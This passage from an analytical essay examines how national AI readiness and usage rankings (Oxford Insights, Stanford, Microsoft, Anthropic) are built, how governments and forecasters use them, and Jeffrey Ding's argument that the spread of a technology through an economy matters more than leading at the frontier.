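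That comparison is unfair to Oxford Insights, which scored governments, not laboratories. Stanford's index would probably do better, since it ranks China second, but it counts notable models among its indicators, so the test would be partly circular.

AI use is closer to what a readiness index should predict. Three of the 2019 top ten (Singapore, the United Kingdom and France) are in Microsoft's top ten for AI use in early 2026. The ten richest countries per person in 2019, excluding those with fewer than 2 million people, include five of Microsoft's top ten. All ten countries in the table almost certainly have above-average use, since the world figure was 17.8%, but so do most rich countries.

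Among the ten countries, the correlation between the two rank orders is about 0.43. In a sample this small, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five. Without Singapore and Japan, which are first and last on both measures, the correlation falls to about −0.1. So the check can't show whether the index predicts usage.

A larger study would face a harder problem, because rich countries do well on both measures. In early 2025 data, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between Microsoft's usage rates and income per person. If Oxford's scores correlate with income at about 0.63, and usage at 0.83, income alone would make the scores correlate with usage at roughly

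0.63 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52

A study that found a correlation of 0.5 between readiness and later usage would therefore have shown only that rich countries use more AI.

The 2021 Oxford Insights edition does no better on the most striking cases. It ranked Japan 12th, the United Arab Emirates 19th and New Zealand 23rd, according to Global Government Forum. Microsoft ranked them 48th, 1st and 7th in early 2026.

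South Korea shows why usage is hard to forecast from national conditions. Its usage rate was 25.9% in the first half of 2025, 37.1% in early 2026 and 40.6% in the second quarter, when it reached 12th place, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Microsoft attributes much of the rise in late 2025 to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. Measures of Korean readiness in 2019 could not have accounted for a foreign company's later model release.

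Past usage is a better predictor. Microsoft's top ten countries were the same, in the same order, in the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Part of that stability may come from the method, because any error that persists between editions also keeps the order the same.

### How Microsoft and Anthropic count users

Microsoft does not survey anyone. Misra and colleagues start from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to send usage data, and calculate what share of them visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. They then multiply:

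AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to computers × scaling for mobile phones

Each step adds uncertainty. Misra and colleagues leave out people who use the product for less than 90 minutes a month, which in effect assumes that light users adopt AI as often as regular ones. In countries where few people share their data, particularly in parts of Europe, they blend the local figure with the world average. If 60% of a country's sampled users use AI, the world average is 30%, and people there share data half as often as average, the adjusted figure is 45%. Blending protects against extreme results from small samples, but it also shrinks real differences between countries.

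The largest uncertainty may be the mobile step. Microsoft sees mainly computers, so Misra and colleagues estimate mobile use from each country's general web traffic. They then combine the two shares as if computer users and phone users were independent groups:

total = d + m − d × m

where d is the share using AI on a computer and m the share using it on a phone. If both are 45%, the total is about 70%. If the same people use both devices, the true share is 45%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, and expect only a slight overestimate. In a country with heavy use on both devices, it need not be slight.

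The first ranking covers 147 economies, but only 111 have figures of their own, and the rest share a regional average. Misra and colleagues warn that data for Russia, Iran and, in part, China are limited. They don't give individual figures to countries with fewer than 2 million people, including Estonia and Luxembourg, which do well in other rankings.

Anthropic's AI Usage Index uses a different measure, dividing a country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by its share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The top five were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Microsoft ranked Israel 12th and South Korea 25th for the first half of 2025, and the United Arab Emirates, which Microsoft ranked first, was not in Anthropic's top five. By July 2026 Australia was first in Anthropic's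 ranking, with more than six times the use expected from its population (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

Neither company counts the whole market. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and Claude's customers are probably not typical of AI users anywhere. The two sources do agree about income. Anthropic found that 1% more income per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person, so a country twice as rich would have about 1.6 times the use per person.

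A country's rank in AI use also depends on whether the ranking measures total use or use per person. In January 2026 Anthropic ranked India second in total Claude use, behind the United States, but a few months earlier India's use per person had been about a quarter of the world average.

### Rankings in policy documents and forecasts

Governments quote indexes mostly to show strength. In a 2025 briefing, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau cited Stanford's AI Index as ranking India first in AI skill penetration, with a score of 2.8 against 2.2 for the United States. The score is based on LinkedIn data and compares each country with the world average within the same occupations, so it does not show that AI skills are more common among Indians than among Americans. Saudi Arabia and Türkiye go further and set target ranks in their strategies.

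Usage rates are now publicised in the same way. In June 2026 Qatar's state news agency publicised the country's place in the top ten for practical use of AI (Gulf Times, *Qatar in global top 10 in everyday AI use*, 2026). Microsoft's first-quarter list ranked Qatar 10th, with a usage rate of 41.8%. In September Jassem's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) presented the new figures as the Emirates pulling further ahead of Singapore.

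A composite index can also be an input to a forecast. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by the IMF economists Eugenio Cerutti, Antonio Garcia Pascual and colleagues, models the world economy using each country's preparedness for AI, its industries' exposure to AI, and its access to data and technology. The paper estimates that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. This result follows partly from the model's design, because rich countries score higher for preparedness and the model turns preparedness into growth. The projection is reasonable if the IMF's index measures what lets countries benefit from AI, but it can't be used as evidence that the index measures this.

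Forecasts about the most capable models use measures other than national rankings. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, compares the United States and China by computing power and by how far the best Chinese company trails the best American one. It puts China's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power at about 12% and the best Chinese company about six months behind, a lag within the range that later tests found. The Economist's projection for 2028 uses counts of researchers.

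Computing power and model lag have units, so a forecaster can ask how large a model a given stock of chips could train, or what a six-month lag would mean if progress doubled in speed. A score of 36.95 doesn't support similar estimates. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes advanced model development and large-scale computing as concentrated in a small number of countries, so there is little computing power or model lag to compare for most of the others.

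### Leading or spreading

All of these forecasts assume that developments at the frontier matter most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power between countries when they spread through many industries, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one that adopts the technology widely, even if another country invented it or dominates the industry that makes it.

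Ding's historical cases support the point. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in several electronics industries, yet the United States spread computers through its economy more successfully. Ding attributes much of the difference to skills, arguing that a large supply of ordinary engineers, trained to common standards and connected to industry, mattered more than a few brilliant laboratories.

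On Ding's view, the most quoted AI rankings count the wrong things, because elite conference papers and frontier models measure invention rather than the spread of AI use. The United States does not lead in use. Microsoft's figures still ranked it 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* similarly concluded that leadership in innovation and infrastructure is critical but not enough by itself. Microsoft sells AI products and gains if governments worry about adoption, but this conclusion fits its data. The company also publishes separate indices for the frontier, infrastructure and diffusion, as its *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) explains.

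The main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own improvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into a much shorter time, and that a lead of even a year or two could then be decisive militarily. If AI systems increasingly improve their successors, the advantage could go to whoever has the best models and the most chips long before the technology has spread through the economy. The disagreement is largely about speed. Ding's evidence comes from changes that took decades, so it is of little use for judging a contest that might be over in a few years.

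Progress at the frontier can also drive adoption abroad, so the two processes are less separate than the argument implies. South Korean usage, for example, jumped when an American company released a model that was better in Korean. A country that widely adopts foreign models may gain a great deal, but it also depends on companies and governments that could restrict access.

Usage rates don't show whether Ding is right either. His argument is about productivity across whole industries, while Microsoft measures how many people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as much toward a country's rate as an engineer who has agents working all day.
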